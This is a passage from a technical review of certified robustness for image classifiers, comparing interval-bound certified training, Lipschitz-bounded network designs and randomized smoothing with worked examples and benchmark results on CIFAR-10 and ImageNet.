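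Their remaining argument is theoretical. NP-completeness is a problem for someone who must be able to certify any network, but a designer needs just one function that is accurate, robust, and easy to check. They cite a 2023 result by Leino, one of them, that such a function always exists if inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart. A simple check based on the function's Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs) determines exactly whether it is robust.

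Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find this function, and that a ReLU network needs more capacity to approximate it than to be robust. So far, training with interval bounds has not come close to it on harder problems. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reported a certified accuracy of 32% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and the best method in *CTBENCH* reached 35% seven years later. Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method over its whole range of trade-offs and concluded that recent advances are much smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially at larger radii.

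### The verified loss

Training for robustness means choosing weights that minimise the average, over the training examples, of the worst-case loss:

worst-case loss at x = the maximum of ℓ(x′) over all x′ in the ball around x.

Here ℓ is the ordinary training loss, which is high when the network scores the correct class low relative to the other classes. Training minimises a maximum, and finding that maximum is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training replaces the maximum with the loss at a point found by an attack, which may be well below the true maximum but never above it. Certified training replaces the maximum with an upper bound.

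The usual loss, cross-entropy, makes such a bound easy to construct. For correct class y it is

ℓ = ln(1 + the sum over rivals r of exp(f(x)ᵣ − f(x)ᵧ)),

so it depends only on each rival's lead over the correct class, and it rises with every lead. Suppose a verifier has proved that the correct class beats rival r by at least mᵣ everywhere in the ball, where mᵣ may be negative. Putting these bounds into the formula gives the verified loss:

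verified loss = ln(1 + the sum over rivals r of exp(−mᵣ)).

No input in the ball can have a higher loss than the verified loss. If the verified loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the sum is below 1, so every mᵣ must be positive. The verifier has then certified that training example for the current weights.

The three-ReLU network g from the earlier example has a margin of 0.3 throughout the ball. With two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. The adversarial loss uses the true margin, which is the lowest an attack can find, so it is 0.55. Interval bound propagation can prove only that the margin is at least −1.7, so the verified loss is 1.87. For the second network, which outputs a constant 0.3, both losses are 0.55. Adversarial training therefore gives no reason to prefer either network, while certified training strongly favours the weights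 of the second.

Gradient descent can only act on this preference if the loss changes gradually as the weights do. Consider the family

gₛ(x) = s × [ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1] + 0.3, for x in [−1, 1].

With s = 1 this is g, and with s = 0 it is the constant network. The bracket equals zero everywhere in the ball, so every member of the family computes the same function there. The network is already robust at s = 1, but the interval bound is 0.3 − 2s, so intervals can certify it only once s falls below 0.15. At s = 1 the verified loss rises by about 1.69 per unit of s, so a gradient step makes s smaller. Actual training adjusts each weight separately and would change the function too, but the family isolates the part of the loss that concerns only the verifier.

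### How training shrinks the intervals

In a large network, the same pressure acts on every layer. A linear layer multiplies the half-widths of its input intervals by the absolute values of its weights. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) found that most linear and convolutional layers widen intervals by a factor of 10 to 100, and these factors multiply from layer to layer. The loss depends on a rival class's lead at the centre plus the half-width of that lead, so training can reduce it either by classifying the centre more confidently or by narrowing the intervals.

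Smaller weights and inactive neurons both make the intervals narrower. If the whole input interval of a ReLU lies below zero, its output is exactly 0, so the output interval has no width. Müller and colleagues observed that trained networks tend to have more inactive ReLUs than active ones. Smaller weights and inactive neurons also limit what the network can compute, so narrower intervals tend to conflict with ordinary accuracy.

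Gowal and colleagues trained a small network with two inputs on 13 points. They sampled the outputs that the network could reach from one ball and drew the interval bounds around them. The bounds started very loose and tightened during training. On full datasets, they compared the errors that intervals and a nearly exact solver could guarantee after training. For handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, the two figures were 8.21% and 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they were 55.88% and 49.98%, so training doesn't always close the gap.

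Adversarial training can have a weaker effect of the same kind. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found that the interval-based loss of adversarially trained networks was lower when the attack used more steps. They attribute this to multi-step attacks making the network more linear around each input. A network trained without verification in mind can therefore become somewhat easier to verify, though usually not enough for interval bounds to certify it.

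Certified training is unstable if it starts at the full radius. The intervals are then very wide, and the loss consists mostly of width, with little information about how to classify anything. Gowal and colleagues therefore start at ε = 0, where the intervals are single points and the verified loss equals the ordinary loss, and raise ε slowly to its target. For g, the interval bound at radius ε is 0.3 − 2ε, so it starts at the true margin and loosens as ε grows. They also minimise

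κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss,

and lower κ from 1 to ½ during training. Their experiments showed that the schedule for ε was necessary. The early schedules took hundreds of passes through the training data. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Shi and colleagues shortened them in 2021 with better-scaled starting weights, normalisation layers and an extra penalty.

### From linear programs to intervals

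*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), an early paper on certified training, used the triangle relaxation rather than intervals alone. This relaxation turns bounding the margin into a linear program. Solving one for every image and every rival class would take far too long, but every linear program has a dual problem, and any feasible solution to the dual, even a poor one, gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual has almost the same form as backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training. Once the neurons' ranges are known, a single modified backward pass gives a differentiable bound for training.

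Their method fixes the line below each unstable ReLU at slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the limits of its input. In g this slope is ½, so the bound is −0.2 and the loss is 0.80, which is much closer to the true worst case of 0.55 than 1.87 is. But the method also needs bounds for every hidden neuron, which makes it slow. Gowal and colleagues timed a later version on one small network. Each pass through the training data took two minutes, compared with 3.5 seconds for intervals, 8.5 for adversarial training and 1.5 for ordinary training.

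In 2018 Mirman and colleagues passed intervals and more precise shapes through the network during training. They added to the ordinary loss a small penalty based on the worst-case margin the verifier could prove. Gowal and colleagues showed that intervals alone were enough with the right training procedure. Besides using a schedule for ε, they computed cross-entropy from the bounds and merged the subtraction of class scores into the last layer. Suppose a neuron z lies between 0 and 1, the correct class scores z + 0.1, and the rival scores z. Bounding each score separately guarantees only a margin of at least 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. Subtracting the scores first cancels z and gives the exact margin, 0.1.

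CROWN-IBP (Zhang et al., 2020) combines the two approaches. It uses intervals for the hidden neurons and CROWN's linear bounds for the final output. During training it gradually shifts weight from the linear bound to the interval bound, so the last stage can be plain IBP training. With a lower line of slope 0 or 1, the linear bound for g is −0.7, and halfway through the shift the loss would use a margin of −1.2. Moving to a looser bound can help because tighter relaxations often produce losses that are harder to optimise.

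### SABR and MTL-IBP

Unlike the methods so far, the strongest recent ones do not put a sound bound for the whole ball into the loss. Müller and colleagues argued that intervals over the whole ball push the network too hard towards simplicity, while an attack at a single point does not push it hard enough to make it verifiable. Their method, SABR, runs a PGD attack, places a small box of radius λε around the point it finds, moves the box inwards if part of it lies outside the ball, and passes only this box through the network as intervals. As λ approaches 0, this becomes adversarial training, and with λ = 1 it is IBP training.

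For g, the interval bound over any box of radius λ is 0.3 − 2λ. With λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 and the loss is 0.64, which puts only mild pressure on the weights to change.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, tried something simpler. Their MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of the two losses:

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × verified loss.

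With α = ½, the loss for g is halfway between 0.55 and 1.87, or 1.21.

| Loss | Margin it uses for g | Loss for g |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| SABR, λ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Wong and Kolter | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| MTL-IBP, α = ½ | both 0.3 and −1.7 | 1.21 |
| IBP | −1.7 | 1.87 |

All five losses would be 0.55 for the constant network, so changing the weights without changing the function can lower every loss except the adversarial one.

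The best α depends heavily on the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs near α = ½ at ε = 8/255, but between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255. With α = 0.005 the loss for g is 0.56, so at small radii a very small contribution from the verified loss can be enough. They call a loss "expressive" if a single parameter moves it continuously from the adversarial loss to the verified loss. SABR's loss is also expressive, and the expressive losses they tested gave broadly similar results when carefully tuned. Kaulen and colleagues, however, find that SABR is generally better where ordinary accuracy matters most and MTL-IBP is better where certified accuracy does.

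A training loss can work well without being an accurate estimate of the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this by estimating the worst-case loss with branch and bound, which they ran for 15 seconds on each margin. The training losses that gave the best trade-offs were above this estimate at ε = 2/255 and below it at ε = 8/255.

These hybrid methods weaken the argument from speed. Intervals can usually certify a network trained with IBP alone, in about the time it takes to make two ordinary predictions. SABR and MTL-IBP achieve higher accuracy partly by relying on a stronger verifier after training. Kaulen and colleagues note that even the best complete verifiers often can't resolve hard cases within a reasonable computing budget. A designer who wants to check every input during deployment may therefore have to give up some of that accuracy. The loss isn't always large. On two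 datasets of small ImageNet-type photographs, De Palma and colleagues beat the earlier certified results even without complete verification.

### What training leaves to the verifier

A low verified loss on the training set doesn't certify any new input. Even for a training example, the bound applies only to the weights used to compute it, and the next gradient step changes them. Wong and Kolter claim provable robustness for training data, and they run the bound again for each new input. If the bound doesn't certify the input, they flag it as possibly adversarial. This procedure flags every adversarial example within the threat model, but it also flags some harmless inputs.

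With SABR, a low loss doesn't even certify the training example. Take a network whose margin is

h(x) = 0.3 − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.9), for x in [−1, 1].

At x = 1 the margin is −0.1, so the network is not robust. But h is flat below 0.9, so a PGD attack that starts at 0 has no gradient to follow and stays there. With λ = 0.1, SABR's box runs from −0.1 to 0.1, where the margin is 0.3. This gives a loss of 0.55, below the true worst-case loss of 0.74. An equal mix in MTL-IBP gives 0.65, which is also too low, although the verified half of the mix is correct. A verified loss below 0.69 would prove robustness, but neither 0.55 nor 0.65 is a verified loss. Mao and colleagues describe such losses as unsound but more effective for training than sound ones.

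An unsound training loss doesn't make the final certificate unsound, because the certificate comes from a separate verifier that runs on the finished weights. Müller and colleagues used the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB, and De Palma and colleagues used another branch-and-bound framework with bounds from α,β-CROWN. Gowal and colleagues chose a mixed-integer solver because a network trained with one relaxation may be easy to certify only with that relaxation, which would have made comparisons between methods unfair. They allowed ten minutes per image, tried a linear program if the time ran out, and counted the image as vulnerable if that failed too.

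The two camps therefore often use the same software to prove the same property, that a finished network is locally robust at a given input. Dathathri and colleagues want that proof for the network a developer already has, while Mangal and colleagues would have the developer train a different one.

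## Networks whose design bounds their sensitivity

The kind of certified training that Mangal and colleagues consider most promising controls the network's Lipschitz constant instead of using intervals. A developer can build the network so that this constant has a known upper limit whatever the weights are. A short formula then gives a valid certificate for any weights, and training determines how many inputs it covers.

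### The certificate

Let f(x) be the list of class scores. The scores have joint Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm (Euclidean distance) if

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖₂ for all x and x′.

If an attacker moves the input by a distance δ, the list of scores moves by at most Lδ. The most damaging move lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by the same amount. Each then changes by Lδ/√2, so the gap between them shrinks by √2 × Lδ. The prediction cannot change while this is smaller than the gap, which gives

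certified radius = (top score − runner-up score) / (√2 × L).

Suppose the top score is 0.9, the runner-up is 0.4 and L is 1. The margin is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.354. Papers in this field usually test at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.141, 0.282 and 0.424), so this input passes at the first two radii and fails at the third. A distance of 36/255 lets an attacker change one number in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 numbers by about 0.65 of a level each.

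Multiplying the last layer by ten makes both the margin and L ten times as large, so the certified radius stays the same. Training has to widen the margin relative to L, and there is a limit to this, because the certified radii of two inputs with different predictions can't add up to more than the distance between them. Lai, Huang and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) that such networks have too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Their loss therefore puts less weight on images whose margin is already large. On ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, this change alone raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%.

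### Why multiplying layer bounds is loose

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard. The usual shortcut is to multiply the constants of the layers. For a linear layer the constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector, and for ReLU it is 1. The product is an upper bound on the network's constant, but it can be far larger than the true value.

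In the three-ReLU network g from the earlier example, the first layer multiplies x by 1, −1 and 1, and the last layer combines the results with weights 1, −1 and −1. Each layer has norm √3, so the product of the norms is 3. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, because g has slope 1 below x = −1 and is flat everywhere else. The output of g is already a margin, so its certified radius at 0 is 0.3 divided by the constant. The product gives a radius of 0.1 and the true constant gives 0.3, while the prediction changes only at x = −1.3. The constant network, with L = 0, has a certificate at every radius.

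The product of the layers' norms is a loose bound unless each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Both have norm 2, so the product is 4, although together they return the input unchanged. For ten such pairs, the bound exceeds a million, while the true Lipschitz constant is still 1.

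The rest of the shortfall in g, from 0.3 to 1.3, comes from using one constant for all inputs. A local constant, computed only over the ball, would be smaller, but each input would need its own computation. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that local constants are unnecessary in principle. If a network's local constants certify a finite set of inputs, there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those inputs and certifies them all with one global constant.

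### Keeping the product tight

One solution is to use only orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A chain of them also preserves length, so the product of their norms, 1, is exactly the norm of the whole chain. ReLU would make this bound looser because it can shorten the vector, so designers often replace it with MinMax, which sorts the numbers in pairs and preserves the vector's length.

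An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Lai and colleagues avoid this by training a different matrix V, with fewer columns than rows, and computing the layer from it:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ is a projection, so P² = P. Therefore W² = I − 4P + 4P = I, and since W is symmetric, it is orthogonal for every V with independent columns. Some older constructions only approximate an orthogonal matrix. Lai and colleagues found that one of them, which relies on Newton's method, could lose orthogonality during training. L could then exceed 1, and a certificate that assumed L = 1 could be false.

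Leino and colleagues let the layers stretch and measure by how much. Their GloRo networks multiply the layers' spectral norms and use the result to compute the score of one extra output, which means "not certified":

extra score = the maximum over rivals r of f(x)ᵣ + ε × K(y, r).

Here y is the predicted class, and K(y, r) limits how fast the gap between the scores of y and r can change. K(y, r) is never larger than √2 × L, and is often smaller, because it depends on the particular pair of classes. If the extra score is the highest, the network returns no prediction. Training treats the extra output as a class that is never correct, so the ordinary loss rewards predictions that are both correct and certified.

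On CIFAR-10, for perturbations of up to 36/255, an eight-layer GloRo network reached 77.0% ordinary accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy. A network with the same layout but standard training reached 85.7% ordinary accuracy and 0% certified accuracy. The bound on the GloRo network's Lipschitz constant was 15.8, which is fairly tight because the true value was at least 11.0. Leino and colleagues only had to compute this bound once, so they certified the whole test set in 0.4 seconds. A later version of Wong and Kolter's method took 42 minutes and reached 50.9% certified accuracy. The GloRo network classified 69.2% of images correctly under a PGD attack, so 10.8% of images withstood the attack but were not certified.

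Depth can also make the bound loose. Modern networks use residual blocks, which add a small network's output to its own input, x + g(x). If g has constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. These bounds multiply across blocks, so with K = 1, twelve blocks have a combined bound of 4,096. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) points out that the bound for a block is exact only if x and g(x) point in the same direction where the stretching is greatest, which is unlikely in high dimensions.

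LiResNet is a residual network that makes g linear in each block x + g(x) and puts the non-linear step after the addition. The block x + Wx is a single matrix, I + W, whose norm is easy to compute accurately. If W = −½I, for example, the usual bound, 1 + ‖W‖, is 1.5, but the block's true Lipschitz constant is ½. On CIFAR-10, LiResNet's certified accuracy rose from 65.5% with 6 blocks to 66.6% with 18. A conventional residual network stayed near 60%, and a plain convolutional network fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12 and failed to train with 18.

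### A function that this check certifies exactly

Mangal and colleagues rely on a proof that a single global constant can certify every robust input if the designer is free to choose the function. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) constructs such a function from any classifier. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the classifier's decision boundary, where the prediction changes. The new function gives the predicted class a score of d(x) and every other class a score of 0. The predictions stay the same, and the margin at x becomes d(x).

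If the prediction stays the same when the input moves from x to x′, d changes by no more than the distance moved. If the prediction changes, the line from x to x′ crosses the boundary at some point a. Then d(x) is at most the distance from x to a, and d(x′) is at most the distance from a to x′, so d(x) + d(x′) is at most the distance moved. In both cases, the gap between any two classes changes by no more than that distance, so the gap's constant is 1. The check therefore certifies x at radius ε exactly when d(x) ≥ ε, which is when the classifier is robust there. This requires a separate constant for each pair of classes, as in GloRo. The formula with √2 × L would certify the same function only to about 71% of its true radius.

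If known inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each point the label of its nearest known input has a decision boundary at least ε from every known input. Leino's construction then gives 100% certified accuracy on those inputs.

Training may still fail to find this function, because defining the nearest-input classifier requires the correct label of every input to be certified, and training has labels only for the training set. A function that is perfect on the training images can still misclassify a new one.

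ReLU and MinMax networks need their extra capacity because they are piecewise linear. The edge of their certified region consists of flat pieces, but the points at distance ε from a corner form a curve. Leino's example is f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), with the boundary where f is zero. At (0.4, 0.4), the nearest boundary point is the corner (0, 0), which is 0.57 away, but the margin is 0.4, so at ε = 0.5 the point is robust but fails the check. In d dimensions, a point near a corner can be almost √d × ε from the boundary and still fail.

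More neurons can round off the certified region. Two neurons are enough for the ideal boundary in this example, but Leino needed 200 to certify nearly all the points. He warns that training rounds corners only near training examples, so a new input near another corner may have no certificate even if the boundary there is good. He recommends smooth activation functions, which can produce curves directly. Researchers have since made progress mainly with larger networks and more data.

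### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), the largest attempt so far, trains the orthogonal matrices directly. Each training step multiplies a matrix by one very close to a small rotation, and after every pass through the data, the method replaces the result with the nearest exactly orthogonal matrix. This takes little extra computation, so the researchers could train networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

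The table gives ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255. BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network. CHORD LiResNet, from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), adds orthogonal layers to LiResNet. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Generated images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, certified |
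|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo, 2021 | No | 77.0% | 58.4% | – | – |
| LiResNet, 2023 | No | 81.3% | 66.9% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| CHORD LiResNet, 2023 | Yes | 87.0% | 78.1% | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet, 2025 | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, 2025 | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | – | – |

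Training on generated images accounts for much of the progress. It raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points, more than any design change since 2023. On ImageNet, LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet but leads a BRONet trained on generated images by only half a point. That LipNeXt was trained without generated images, so adding them may improve it.

Larger networks help more at larger radii. At ε = 1 on ImageNet, LiResNet reached 14.2% certified accuracy and 18.8% ordinary accuracy, while LipNeXt reached 22.4% and 41.0%. In a smaller experiment on 400 ImageNet classes, making the networks four times as wide, with about 16 times the parameters, raised certified accuracy at this radius from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making them deeper than 32 layers added less than a percentage point. CIFAR-10 is too small a dataset for larger networks alone to help, and without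 generated images, further growth raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for ε = 2/255, where the limit applies to each number separately. A change of 2/255 to every number in a CIFAR-10 photograph has a Euclidean length of 0.435, just above 108/255. LipNeXt's best certified accuracy at 108/255 is 55.8%, so its certificates, converted to the per-number limit, would cover at most 55.8% of images, compared with 66% for Kaulen's network. The conversion puts LipNeXt at a disadvantage because it was trained for Euclidean distance. Leino and colleagues note that the product of layer bounds is loose when computed directly for the p = ∞ norm.

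### What a developer has to rebuild

The formula is valid for any network with a finite L, but for an ordinary network the bound is usually so large that the certificate is useless, as the 0% for standard training shows. A developer who wants these certificates for an existing model has to replace the layers that stretch too much and retrain it. An auditor who receives only the finished weights can't do this.

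Transformers need a more drastic change, because standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, and the weights depend on products of the items. For example, suppose the items are the numbers 0, a and −a, and the first item's output weights each item in proportion to the exponential of its product with the first. If the first item moves slightly away from 0, its output changes (1 + 2a²)/3 times as much. This factor is 67 when a = 10, and it grows without limit as a increases. Limiting the size of the inputs would give a finite bound, but it could be very large.

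In 2023, Hu, Zou and colleagues tried versions of attention that have a Lipschitz bound and found that the resulting transformers certified fewer images than LiResNet. They suspect that the available bounds for attention are too loose. LipNeXt doesn't use attention. It combines information from different parts of an image by shifting some of the values at each position one position up, down, left or right, which doesn't change the length of the vector. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only single-channel convolutions that preserve length exactly, provided the image wraps around at its edges. Without the shifts, LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

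## The case for a guarantee that holds for any classifier

Every certificate described so far requires the network's weights, and the Lipschitz formula is useful only for networks of a special design. A company that sends its photographs to a commercial image-recognition service cannot see the weights or change the design. It can still use randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers on noisy copies of the input, because the certificate requires only the winning label's share of the vote.

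### From a vote share to a radius

Let F be the base classifier, the one that already exists, and let G be the smoothed classifier around it:

G(x) = the class that F is most likely to return for x + noise.

The noise is Gaussian, drawn independently for each number in the input, with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ that the user chooses. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced this method as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone (*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019).

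Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and F returns A for a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above ½. An attacker who moves the input by δ also moves every noisy copy by δ. The certificate uses no information about F except p, so it has to hold for every classifier that gives A a share p at x, including the one whose share for A falls furthest after the move.

This worst classifier has to label A a set of points with total probability p under the noise around x. To help the attacker, the set should have as little probability as possible under the noise around x + δ. The best way to build it is to compare the two probability densities at each point and take the points with the lowest ratio of new to old first. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. For Gaussian noise the ratio at a point is

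exp((‖δ‖t − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²),

where t is how far the point lies from x in the direction of δ. The ratio depends only on t and rises with it. The worst classifier therefore returns A for every point with t below some threshold and B for every point beyond it. Its decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's move.

In any single direction, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve. Write Φ(s) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below s, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. For A to have a share p at x, the threshold must lie at t = σΦ⁻¹(p). The attacker's move brings the centre of the noise closer to it by ‖δ‖, so A's share becomes

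Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which gives the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. A move of 0.3 would leave A with at least 75% of the vote. With more than two classes, the formula can also use the runner-up's share q:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

If the runner-up gets only 4% and other classes share the remaining 6%, R rises to 0.76.

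Interval bounds couldn't certify the three-ReLU network g from the earlier example at radius 1, and the Lipschitz formula gave a radius of at most 0.3. The network's output is positive for every x above −1.3. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of 0 stays above −1.3 with probability Φ(2.6), or 99.5%, so R is 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.3, the exact distance from 0 to the boundary. Any other weights for the same function would produce the same vote and the same radius.

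The result is exact because g has a single boundary point, which makes it a worst-case classifier. Cohen and colleagues prove that the formula gives the true radius for every linear classifier. They also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, because for any move longer than R, some base classifier with the same shares would make G change its prediction.

### Estimating the vote

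Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run 100 noisy copies of the input through F to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often F returns that class. From the count they compute a lower bound on p that is too high with probability at most 0.001, and they put this bound into the formula. If the bound is ½ or less, the procedure abstains.

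The sampling limits the radius even if F returns the same class for every input. When all n copies agree, the best lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for n = 100,000. This caps R at about 3.81σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to 2.2, so certifying a much larger radius takes more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

The table gives their results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one number by the full range from black to white, or 1,000 numbers by 8 brightness levels each.

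| Radius (Euclidean) | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

In 2019 no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. The figure at radius 1 is still well above the 22.4% that LipNeXt, the largest Lipschitz-bounded network, reached in 2026. However, LipNeXt's certificate is deterministic and takes one pass through the network, while smoothing took 110 seconds per image. The table also covers a sample of only 500 images. Without a certificate, a smoothed prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, although the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

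### Where training returns

The proof makes no assumption about F's training, but a large radius requires F to classify noisy images reliably. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution consists of 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical Euclidean length of 0.5 × √150,528, or 194, about a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify. A network trained only on clean photographs classifies such images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on images with the same level of noise.

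A user of a commercial service can't retrain the network. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) leave it unchanged and put a second network, a denoiser, in front of it to remove the noise before the classifier sees the image. They found that the denoiser works better when it is also trained to make the classifier give the cleaned-up copy the same label as the original than when it is trained only to reconstruct the clean image.

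This kind of training needs gradients from the classifier, which are available with full access to its weights. For classifiers they could only query, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on other classifiers and found that it also worked on the one they wanted to protect. They used this approach on image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. The table shows their results on ImageNet for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier.

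| Base classifier | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| The same network with a denoiser, query access | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| The same network with a denoiser, full access | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 52% | 39% | 29% |

Training on noisy images raises coverage at radius 0.5 from 4% to 52%. The denoiser recovers over half of that gain without changing the classifier, but much less at larger radii, where the noise is stronger.

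A better denoiser can recover more. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, took one that other people had already trained, a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by learning to reverse a process that gradually turns an image into noise. At each step of that process the image has the form

√a × clean image + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a falls from nearly 1 towards 0. Smoothing produces the clean image plus σ times the noise. Multiplied by √a, this has the same form if (1 − a)/a = σ². The certifier therefore finds the step with the right a, rescales the noisy image, lets the diffusion model estimate the clean one, and passes the estimate to an ordinary classifier.

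Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, ran a pipeline of this kind on 2,048 ImageNet images with σ = 0.5. A diffusion model followed by a large vision transformer had a certified accuracy of 51.6% at radius 0.5, versus 47.6% for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. The transformer is a much stronger classifier and had 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 2,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the denoiser. It does show that noise training is no longer necessary to reach this level of certified accuracy. The pipeline might also do better at this radius with less noise, as the networks of Cohen and colleagues did.

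The denoiser, rather than the classifier, now needs suitable training. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that the approach is strong where an accurate denoiser exists for the task, and that the record results on ImageNet relied on a high-fidelity diffusion model of ImageNet itself. Anyone certifying a classifier of X-rays or satellite images may have to train a denoiser first.

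### Whether the certificate is about the right classifier

Dathathri and colleagues exclude smoothing from their comparison of verifiers because it changes the predictor. A certificate for the smoothed classifier G can hold at an input where the original classifier F is fragile. Suppose F labels everything A except for a tiny region next to x, which it labels B. Almost every noisy copy of x misses that region, so G has a large certified radius at x. But an attacker who can query F directly needs only a tiny change to x to get the label B. Salman and colleagues likewise note that their method certifies the combination of denoiser and classifier, not the original classifier.

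Defenders of smoothing can reply that people will use the smoothed model. This is a good reply for anyone who controls what the user sees, including a customer who applies smoothing to a commercial service before relying on its answers. It doesn't help an auditor assessing a product that already runs F without noise. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN is still the right tool for that auditor, if the network is small enough.

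Deploying G also reduces accuracy. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, report that smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy by 3% at σ = 0.05 and 12% at σ = 0.15. With 100,000 copies, the certified radius at those noise levels is at most 0.19 and 0.57, respectively.

They add that even G is not what runs in practice. G is defined by exact probabilities, while the deployed system takes a vote among finitely many random copies and may give different answers to the same image. Take the earlier example with σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and R = 0.64. An attacker who moves the input by 0.6 stays within the certified radius but could reduce A's share to as little as 53%. With 100 votes and two classes, B would then win a majority about 23% of the time.

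Cohen and colleagues deal with this by abstaining when the vote is close, which keeps the chance of returning a class other than G(x) at or below 0.1%. An attacker just inside the radius can then force many abstentions, but hardly ever a wrong answer. These abstentions matter little if a person reviews the image later, but much more if a vehicle has to act on it at once.

### The price of using only vote shares

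The formula has to cover the most fragile classifier with the observed vote share, and real classifiers are usually less fragile. Maho and colleagues ran three attacks that use only queries, and these needed changes at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. Part of the gap exists because attacks limited to 2,000 queries are weak, so the true radii may be much closer to the certified ones than this figure suggests.

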